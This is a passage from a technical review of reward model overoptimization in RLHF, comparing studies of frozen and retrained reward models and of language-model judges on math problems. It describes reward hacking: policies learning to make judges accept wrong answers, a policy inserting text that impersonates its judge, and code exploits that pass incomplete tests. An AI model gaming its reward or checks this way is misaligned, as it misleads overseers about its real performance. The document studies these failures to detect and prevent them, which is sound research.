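They tried this on a toy problem with one prompt, where an answer is a point in a square. The gold reward has many small peaks and troughs, and the starting policy draws points from a bell curve around the center. The reward model has one hidden layer of four units, far too few to represent such a surface. It was accurate on pairs from the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the gold reward rose and then fell. After 200,000 samples, they retrained it with the weighted pairs. The new reward model was more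 accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum within three iterations, whereas it stagnated with the original reward model.

The team plotted these accuracies without stating their values. The drop alone wouldn't prove a fault in the frozen reward model, since a trained policy's answers may be more alike and so harder to rank. Comparing it with the retrained model gives better evidence, because both rank pairs from the same policy. Harder pairs therefore can't explain any accuracy that the retrained model recovers. The team chose a network too small for its task, so the toy experiment can't show how large this fault is in a real reward model.

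### What the language experiments measured

The same paper reports gold scores and win rates for its language experiments, not an accuracy curve. The policies, Pythia and Qwen models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, summarized Reddit posts or answered short chat requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's answer above a reference answer. In summarization with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, ordinary PPO had an average win rate of 62.9% over three runs. The full method, which retrained the reward model twice, at intervals of 100,000 samples, averaged 73.6%.

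That gain is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because the method changes two other things at each retraining. It moves the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the latest one. It also restarts the optimizer and the value network, which predicts the expected reward and serves as PPO's baseline. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately, with one run each:

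| Summarization run | Win rate | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| Restarted optimizer and value network | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| Moved KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model still in place, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points gained in win rate. The penalty was therefore keeping ordinary PPO too close to the starting policy while the reward model could still guide it further. If the reward model had become useless at that distance, letting the policy move further should have lowered the win rate. Weakening the penalty also helped, though no strength the team tried matched the full method.

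The remaining 4.2-point gap is weak evidence because it comes from two single runs. In the three-run comparison, the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 points for the full method and 2.7 for PPO. Those runs also differed in their starting policies and labels, so runs that share both may vary less.

It's also unclear whether the weighting produced those points. The probability ratio for a text is a product over its tokens, so raw weights vary widely. In the language experiments, the team therefore used a version of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 1.002, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. The retrained reward model therefore learned from nearly the same data as the original, with nearly the same emphasis.

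The ablation has no control in which an unweighted reward model is retrained at the same points. Retraining alone may help because a new model has somewhat different random errors from the ones the policy has learned to exploit. Separate runs without the cap used powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, and their win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. There is no sign that stronger weighting helped more.

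More frequent retraining also gave worse results. This is some evidence against the idea that an outdated reward model was the main obstacle, but the team suspects that the value network caused the worse results, because it is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each restart.

### Human labels on two policies' answers

Low agreement with people can have causes other than training against the proxy. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to answer questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They made ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality by varying the amount of training data. They then had the best and the fifth-best policy answer the same 1,000 questions, which were meant for reinforcement learning.

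Annotators with expertise in computer science picked the better answer in each pair. They could use search engines and didn't know which policy had written which answer. The team counted a mismatch when their best reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected. The mismatch rate is 35% in the abstract and approximately 40% in the main text, while an appendix gives a match rate of 60.5%. Agreement was therefore about 60% to 65%, depending on which figure is right.

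Both policies had learned only from example answers and had not yet trained against a reward model, so the result doesn't show how fast agreement falls during optimization. Each pair also compares answers from two different policies, so the measure differs slightly from on-policy accuracy. Still, the result shows how low agreement can be at the start of a run.

The reward model wasn't much better on familiar pairs, with an apparent accuracy of 66.1% on held-out StackExchange preferences. (The appendix lists this number under policy performance and 5.24 under reward model performance, but policies were scored from 1 to 10 and reward models in percentages, so the headings are evidently swapped.) In the random-noise baseline, the drop from 66.1% to 60.5% requires only that the spread of scores shrink to 62% of its value on the held-out pairs, which is plausible for two versions of the same model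 answering the same question.

Disagreement among annotators would lower the match rate further. Lu and colleagues don't report how many annotators they used or how often the annotators agreed. In OpenAI's summary experiment, two labelers agreed on about 70% of pairs from the starting policies. If labelers make independent errors and are equally reliable on every pair, 70% agreement means each picks the better answer about 82% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then have a mismatch rate of about 18%.

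The team repeated the analysis with larger Llama 2 models and found match rates of 60.7% at 13 billion parameters and 60.4% at 70 billion. They concluded that scaling up doesn't remove the discrepancy. But accuracy on the held-out pairs rose by only 1.5 points over the same range. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of a match rate is also about 1.5 points, so the test was too small to detect an equal improvement on the policies' answers.

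The mismatches seem to matter for training. When the team removed the questions with a mismatch and reran PPO, GPT-4 rated the resulting policy significantly higher. The improvement may not be entirely due to removing the reward model's mistakes, because questions with a mismatch are also likely to be ones where answers are hard to compare.

### Weekly labels for Llama 2

Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's answers, as Anthropic did in 2022. Meta did this routinely for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), which went through five versions. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between answers from two model variants, producing more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches.

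Meta's team wrote, citing earlier research, that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless the model sees answers from the newest policy. Their own accuracy curves show how additional labels help a newly trained reward model. They held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy generally rose with more batches and larger models, and it had not leveled off by the end. To measure how quickly an old reward model degrades, the team would have had to freeze it and test it separately on each later batch.

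Such a test would also need to control for how close the answers were. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred their choice, and the accuracy of the final helpfulness reward model depended heavily on that rating:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

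If the share of pairs in the top category fell by 20 percentage points in a later batch and the share in the bottom category rose by 20, accuracy would drop by 5 points even if the reward model got no worse within any category. This could easily happen as policies improve and their answers become more alike.

An outside reward model gives a rough idea of how much accuracy might drop on unfamiliar answers. The reward model from Open Assistant, an open-source chatbot project, agreed with annotators on 67.7% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8% in Meta's, a difference of 14 points. For Meta's own reward model, the difference was 9 points (72.0% and 63.2%), so Meta's pairs seem to have been harder. The other 5 points may come from unfamiliar answers, but they could equally come from Meta's guidelines for annotators, which the outside model had never learned.

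Meta's team checked for overoptimization by comparing their reward models with a more general one trained on public preference data. They saw no divergence and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason, but they had no version without updates to compare with. Their own reward models had also learned from public preference data, so they may have shared errors with the general model that this check couldn't reveal.

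### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle under controlled conditions. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and proxies with 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labeled them. They then trained a new proxy and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They got the best results by training each proxy on all the comparisons so far and starting each policy from the original one.

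With that setup, the gap between the average proxy score and the average gold score narrowed from round to round. The gold score reached at a given KL distance also rose, but by less each round, and began to level off after three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances.

The later proxies were trained on newer data and more of it, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first. In OpenAI's 2022 gold-model experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, so the first proxy here may have been poor before optimization began.

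Wolf and colleagues also trained each proxy on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. The fourth round still avoided the collapse seen in the first, so newer answers helped even though the amount of data was the same. Training on all the comparisons worked better, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, so the older labels were still useful.

Every 300 steps, the team also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions, after rescaling both to the same average and variance. The difference between the distributions shrank at first, as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the proxy's training data. It then grew at high KL distances in all four rounds, fastest in the first. This suggests that each new proxy is most reliable on answers similar to those from the policies that supplied its comparisons, and that enough optimization will move the next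 policy's answers outside that range.

This measure compares the two sets of scores as a whole, regardless of which answer received which score, so it isn't pairwise accuracy either. If scores were symmetric around their average, a proxy that ranked every answer in reverse order would show no discrepancy.

These results also don't show how many steps or nats of optimization a reward model stays reliable for. The 200-nat figure is where the first round's gold score turned negative, and the score must have peaked well before that. The figure also comes from very small models and a proxy with only 1,000 comparisons.

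Retraining the proxy did not fix policies that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of starting afresh, the average gold score of overoptimized policies didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety in the policies' answers, which leaves later training little to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer weights worked better but couldn't recover the worst runs.

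### When retraining falls short

The length of the runs that supply the feedback may limit how long a corrected reward stays valid. *Repairing Reward Functions* tested this outside language tasks, on rewards its method had corrected using human-style preferences.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that the corrected rewards generally still worked for new policies and longer runs. The exception was a simulated glucose-monitoring task, where the policy got worse when training lasted much longer than the runs used for the correction. The paper recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as those runs lasted.

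New labels may fail to correct the errors that a policy exploits. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from. In their simulation, a small network learned from a rolling set of 50 recent answers, with 5 added at each iteration. The policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away from it, even though every label was correct.

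This failure was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and larger networks often did much better. Small networks may fail this way because, as in the straight-line example, a model that can't fit every region loses accuracy where it has no recent data, and the policy can then move into those regions.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a correction that accounts for how an answer would change the next reward model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, it beat ordinary retraining in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. That version had the advantage of using gold labels to choose answers, and a version that chose answers without them won 55%. The language test measured the policies' win rates, not the reward models' accuracy. It also had no frozen reward model, so it doesn't show that retraining did more harm than leaving the proxy alone.

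*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a 3-billion-parameter reward model using the policy's own answers, then evaluates the reward model on six established test sets. These test sets are fixed, so the scores don't show whether the updates kept the reward model accurate on the current policy's answers.

A frozen reward model can keep tracking the gold labels as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge calibrated before training scored 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy as it learned. An answer key supplied the gold labels. The judge's calibration error on those answers was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model. The gap between its average reward and the policy's true accuracy stayed flat throughout the run.

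## Language-model judges checked against an answer key at each training step

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, such as the final number in a math problem or a function that must pass unit tests. Most other tasks have no such program, so a learned model must supply the reward, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains. That model is increasingly a *generative reward model*, or judge, which is a language model that gives its assessment in words. Some judges write a critique, while others give only a verdict such as yes or no, and the probability of that word becomes the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes both kinds and notes that they perform better on unfamiliar data than models that output only a score. People can also read a critique to see why an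 answer scored badly, an advantage that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists alongside higher accuracy.

Developers of large models now combine verifiers with language-model judges. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using a verifier for each task with a checkable answer. For other tasks, a generative reward model compared the policy's response with a fixed reference response, and the developers converted the result into a win rate. For research reports, a judge marked requirements as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the developers reduced the three marks to two reward values. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 also report using a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify.

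Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that developers who use a judge also don't need to build a separate reward for every task. They think it natural to use one generation of models to judge the training of the next, in which case the judge would often be weaker than the policy.

Mathematics is a good place to test language-model judges because answers can be checked without them. Researchers can train a policy on a judge's scores, hide the answer key from both models, and use the key only to check the scores, which gives a gold label for every sample at almost no cost. Two experiments from late 2026 used this method and got opposite results. In one, the judges ended up accepting between 47% and 99% of the policy's wrong answers. In the other, the judge's average score stayed below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run.

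### False positives and the fooled fraction

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judges were eight frozen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 pairings of judge and policy, with two to four runs each.

The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and predicted whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probability the judge assigned to "Yes" than to "No". Before training, Wang calibrated this score with two parameters fitted to the untrained policies' answers. At each step, the policy generated eight answers to each of eight problems. The runs lasted 150 to 250 steps and used no KL penalty.

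For each pairing, Wang set a threshold that 80% of the policy's right answers passed before training. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that pass this threshold. Since judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept at the start, Wang also calculated a *fooled fraction*:

fooled fraction = (current rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers before training and 44 of 100 at a later step. The increase of 24, divided by the 80 it originally rejected, gives a fooled fraction of 0.3. A fraction of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as before training, and 1 means it accepts all of them.

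Onset means the first step at which the fooled fraction is at least 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows. Wang originally chose a threshold of 0.5, but some runs never reached it. Judges can have very different error rates at onset. A judge that starts by accepting 16% of wrong answers accepts 41% at a fooled fraction of 0.3, while one that starts at 56% accepts 69%.

Neither measure accounts for the right answers. Even a uniform rise in scores, which doesn't change the ranking, lets more wrong answers past the fixed threshold. In one of Wang's pairings, the judge ranked 87% of right–wrong pairs correctly before training, and its false positive rate then rose from 22% to 54%. If the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a uniform shift could explain the whole rise. The judge would then accept 96% of right answers and still rank 87% of pairs correctly.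 A rising false positive rate shows that the judge's verdicts have become less trustworthy, but one also needs the policy's accuracy to tell whether the reward is pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

### Results for twelve pairings

The table gives Wang's results for every pairing. The third column shows how often, before training, the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one, with pairs drawn from across all the problems. Held-out accuracy is the policy's accuracy on 200 test problems when it always chooses the most likely next token.

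| Judge | Policy | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly at the start | False positive rate, start → steps 101–150 | Onset, in steps | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 75.9% | 43% → 99% | 12.9 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 74.0% | 45% → 99% | 14.0 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 82.9% | 27% → 89% | 17.2 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
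| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 84.4% | 27% → 86% | 17.4 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 76.2% | 45% → 91% | 18.7 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 84.2% | 28% → 76% | 23.0 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 88.5% | 16% → 47% | 49.4 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 67.7% | 56% → 98% | 17.0 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 70.2% | 55% → 99% | 18.0 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
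| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 80.8% | 36% → 78% | 22.5 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 69.7% | 54% → 91% | 34.4 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 87.3% | 22% → 54% | 44.8 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |

Onset came after 13 to 49 steps on average, when the policy had trained on only about 830 to 3,200 answers. For the smaller policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the KL distance at onset was 5.0 to 7.3 nats, slightly more than best-of-256 sampling reaches. For the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 13.5 to 15.8 nats, but Wang had this measurement for only two of the four runs.

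Held-out accuracy stayed flat under the best judge and fell under the weaker ones. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint. The drops in accuracy are better evidence than the false positive rates that the reward was harmful, because a uniform shift in scores could raise false positive rates without making the policy less accurate.

Accuracy on the policies' own training samples rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang traced most of this early rise to less random sampling, meaning that the policies more consistently gave answers they already favored. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the two policies' sampled answers to the held-out problems were 13 and 23 points more accurate, while their most likely answers were 0.4 and 3.5 points more accurate, too little to distinguish from chance.

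In 33 of the 42 runs, onset came before the ten-step window with the highest accuracy on training samples. Stopping at onset would therefore often have ended training while sampled answers were still improving.

### A control with the answer key as the reward

The flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too short or too crude for these policies to learn anything. To test this, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. After 150 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy under the best judge can't be attributed to the judge.

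There is also little evidence that the larger policy does worse when trained with the best judge than with the answer key. On the same 200 problems, it finished at 61% accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter judge and 65% with the answer key, a difference of only about one standard error of either accuracy. But with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge it fell to 43%, a drop far too large to be chance.

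### What the accepted errors looked like

Most of the wrong answers that passed came from ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution a score of 0.82.

Of 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang examined, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In nearly every pairing, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so padding wasn't what got them accepted. The policies wrote answers like these before training, and the judges accepted some of them, but training made such answers more common.

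Checking against the answer key also catches errors that several judges share. Zhou (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy judge its own answers to GSM8K problems, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were right. Other models that had taken no part in the training accepted many of the same mistakes. The false positive rate rose from 76% to 92% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge.

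The errors in Wang's runs carried over less to a second judge. On wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, a Llama judge had a fooled fraction of 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger one. On those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges, its fooled fraction was between 0.07 and 0.36. A second judge may therefore miss most of the exploited errors or catch nearly all of them, depending on the models.

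### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Wang mainly asked whether the speed of this process depends on how good the judge is or on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. Kenton and colleagues argue that the problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult math problems, with a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The policy was slightly less accurate than the judge on these problems at first, but soon became more accurate.

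As the reward rose, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the decline came sooner. The earlier decline fits both explanations, because weakening the judge lowers its quality and also changes the gap.

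To separate the two, Wang compared pairings in which the better judge had the smaller advantage over its policy. He defined the capability gap as

gap = log odds that the judge ranks a right–wrong pair correctly − log odds that the policy solves a held-out problem

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge ranked 84.4% of the smaller policy's pairs correctly, which is log odds of 1.69. The policy solved 33% of problems, which is log odds of −0.71, so the gap is 2.40. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, the gap is 1.49.

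A wider gap did not protect the judge in either comparison. If it had, the first pairing would have reached onset no sooner than the second. Instead, it reached onset 2.6 times sooner, at less than half the KL distance, and its final fooled fraction was 0.82, compared with 0.41 for the second. In the other comparison, the pairing with a gap of 1.76 reached onset after 14 steps, and the one with a gap of 0.99 took 22.5.

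These comparisons are evidence that the gap isn't the only cause, but they don't show that judge quality is the cause. Across the 12 pairings, the onset step had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judge's initial ranking accuracy and 0.15 with the gap. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.91. The study design also makes the two predictors hard to separate, because the gap is the judge's log odds minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies.

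The evidence is stronger that initial ranking accuracy is related to how deeply a judge is fooled. Its correlation with the final fooled fraction was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is too narrow because it treats the 12 pairings as independent, although they share judges and policies. Larger judges also did better within each family. With the smaller policy, the final fooled fraction was 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 for the Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively.

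Size doesn't explain the differences between families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Initial ranking accuracy doesn't explain all the differences either. The smallest Qwen3 judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge both ranked about 70% of the larger policy's pairs correctly, but onset came at 18 steps for the Qwen3 judge and 34 for the Llama judge.

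Wang's experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the policy, the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems while the policy solved 61%. Its onset came at about the same time as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge's. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left little room for their final levels to differ.

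### A calibrated judge with 27 billion parameters

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, by Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor, describes the experiment in which the judge remained reliable. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the judge. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a specially trained output layer that takes a question and a list of options and gives a probability for each option. Here the question was whether the final answer was correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor presented the two options in both orders and used the average probability of "correct" as the score. They then calibrated the scores on 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models and kept the judge frozen.

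The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each of the 100 steps used eight answers to each of 32 problems. A separate run used a comparison judge built from the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and calibration procedure. This judge's probabilities came from the model's ordinary next-token predictions.

Both judges improved the policy. These are the results on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems:

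| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward shows that not just any reward would have helped this policy. The difference between the two judges is within the noise, because each result comes from a single run and evaluating one checkpoint twice gave scores about 1 point apart.

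FuturixAI's judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the comparison judge. Both judges scored answers too low on average. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for FuturixAI's judge and 0.09 to 0.13 below for the other.

Most of the difference in calibration error comes from these low scores. Calibration error adds the gaps in score ranges where a judge is too generous to those where it is too harsh, while the average gap subtracts one from the other. Using the midpoint of each range of gaps, these two measures give about 0.062 of harshness and 0.012 of generosity for FuturixAI's judge, and about 0.126 and 0.016 for the comparison judge. The two judges barely differ in generosity, which is the error a policy exploits.

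The calibration errors pool all 25,600 answers, so they don't show whether calibration got worse as the policy trained. The flat gap between average reward and accuracy doesn't show this either, because the gap can stay the same while the judge gets much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, if 70% of answers are right and the judge gives right answers an average of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.07, the average reward is 0.65 and the gap is −0.05. If those averages later change to 0.80 and 0.30, the gap is still −0.05. Calibration errors for successive groups of steps would reveal such a change.

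Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured how the judges ranked answers to the same problem. When exactly one of the eight answers was right, FuturixAI's judge put it first 59.3% of the time and the comparison judge 52.3%, against 12.5% for random guessing. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spreads, the judges would score a right answer above a wrong one to the same problem about 87% and 84% of the time. Across all problems, the rates were 95.6% and 94.3%, which are higher because they include many easy comparisons, such as a right answer to a simple problem with a wrong answer to a hard one.

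### Overconfidence on hard problems

In a separate 50-step run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems where the untrained policy got at most three of eight answers right. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its calibration error rose to 0.11.

The policy need not have exploited anything to cause this. A judge's calibration depends on how common right answers are, and 36% of the answers used for calibration were right. If right and wrong answers otherwise looked the same to the judge in both sets, the lower share of right answers would multiply the correct odds by

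(0.17/0.83) / (0.36/0.64) = 0.36

A score of 0.50 should then mean a 27% chance that the answer is right. The same effect may explain why scores were slightly low in the main run, where the policy probably solved far more than 36% of its problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose correcting for the difference by recalibrating the judge on about 100 labeled answers to hard problems.

The hard-problem run also provides the measurement closest to Wang's. Throughout training, the judge scored 9% to 10% of wrong answers above 0.5, with no upward trend. This threshold was stricter than Wang's, since only 65% of right answers passed it. If the scores are normally distributed, about 19% of wrong answers would have passed a threshold that admits 80% of right ones. That is close to the starting rates of Wang's best judge (16% and 22%), so on hard problems the much larger judge was about as good as Wang's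 best judge had been before training.

The policy still improved to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key. The reward in this run also included partial credit for the steps before the first error, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's verdict on the final answer.

### Why the two results may differ

The experiments differ in many ways at once:

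| | Wang | *Calibrated Decision Rewards* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Qwen3, 1.7B |
| Judge | 0.6B to 8B | 27B |
| Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | 68% to 89% before training | 96% during the main run, 89% on hard problems |
| Answers used for calibration | The untrained policies' own | Other models' |
| KL penalty coefficient | None | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
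| Answers per step | 64 | 256 |
| Steps | 150 to 250 | 100, or 50 on hard problems |
| Rewards divided by their spread within each group of eight | Yes | No |

They also report different measures, and a small gap between reward and accuracy can hide a high false positive rate. Zhou gives the relation for a judge that accepts or rejects each answer:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

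The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it stays small when the policy is accurate, however many wrong answers the judge accepts. In one of Zhou's tests, the policy started with 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 0.086 although the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. The policy's accuracy can't be the whole explanation for Wang's result, because Wang's judge ranked 96% of right–wrong pairs correctly. It could not have done so if it had accepted that many wrong answers at Wang's threshold.

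**Judge size and accuracy.** A better judge is the most plausible explanation for the main run. Wang's results also support this, since better judges were fooled less severely. The ratio of judge size to policy size doesn't explain it, because the ratio was about 15 both in FuturixAI's run and when Wang paired a 7-billion-parameter judge with the smaller policy. A judge can also be fooled on problems it is able to solve. Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when it wasn't shown a proposed answer, but after training it accepted 91% of the wrong answers it was shown.

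The evidence that calibration is the cause is weak. Wang also calibrated his judges before training, using the policies' own answers. The comparison judge in the other experiment had twice the calibration error, but its reward–truth gap also stayed within a narrow band and its policy also improved. In both studies, the calibration step does not change the ranking of answers.

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 lowers a policy's reward by only about 0.015 points at 15 nats, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it probably made little difference. A much stronger penalty doesn't by itself stop policies from learning to give wrong answers that their judge rewards. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know, using a coefficient of 0.2 and 120 steps. On the training questions,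 the judge used to train a policy rewarded that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the policies had mostly memorized particular answers that their judge would accept. Wang's policies learned something more general. Most of their problems appeared at most once in training, and the judges also accepted more of their answers to held-out problems.

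**Learning rate and length of training.** By the crude measure of steps multiplied by learning rate, the main run's 100 steps equal about 67 of Wang's. Every pairing in his study had reached its average onset by step 67, so a shorter run or lower learning rate doesn't easily explain the main run's result. It could explain the result of the hard-problem run, whose 50 steps equal about 33 of Wang's, because his best judge took 45 to 49 steps to reach onset. Since Wang's runs lasted longer, the main run can't rule out a decline beginning after step 100.

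**Scaling of rewards.** Wang divided each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group, which may have made exploitation easier. Suppose all eight answers to one problem are wrong, and the judge gives four of them 0.10 and four 0.12. On a second problem, four wrong answers score 0.1 and four right ones score 0.9. The second problem has 40 times as much influence per answer without the division but the same influence with it, even though the policy can learn from the first only which wrong answers the judge scores slightly higher. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that 57% of their groups were either all right or all wrong, and without the division those groups had little effect.

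A policy that makes many mistakes has more wrong answers for a judge to reward. When sampled at the start of training, Wang's policies solved about 22% and 50% of their training problems, which would favor exploitation. The hard-problem run is some evidence that low accuracy isn't the full explanation, because its policy was right only 17% of the time and the false positive rate didn't rise. However, that run was short.

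To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the same problems with each of three judges: Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, FuturixAI's judge and the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They would use both training recipes with each judge and continue every run to the same KL distance. If the 27-billion-parameter judges stayed accurate under Wang's recipe and the 7-billion-parameter judge became inaccurate under both, the judge would be the likely cause. If the 7-billion-parameter judge stayed accurate under the other recipe, researchers could then change one setting at a time, starting with the division by the spread of rewards. Every run should record pairwise accuracy within each group of answers and the false positive rate, with the threshold set the same way each time. The experiment is feasible because Wang's whole study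 took about 67 hours on one A100 graphics processor and FuturixAI has released its judge publicly.

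## When disagreement begins in runs with rubric judges and coding tests

Wang dated the onset of disagreement to the point when the fooled fraction reached 0.3. Other researchers use different signals, and the choice of signal can shift the measured onset in a single run by more than 100 steps.

### Four dates for one run

Suppose a policy writes programs. An incomplete set of tests gives the proxy score, and a complete set gives the gold label. Full solutions score 1 on both. Partial solutions score 1 on the proxy but only 0.5 on the gold label. Exploits pass the incomplete tests without doing the task, so they score 1 on the proxy and 0 on the gold label. All other answers score 0 on both. These numbers are made up.

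| Step | Full solutions | Partial solutions | Exploits | Average proxy score | Average gold score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
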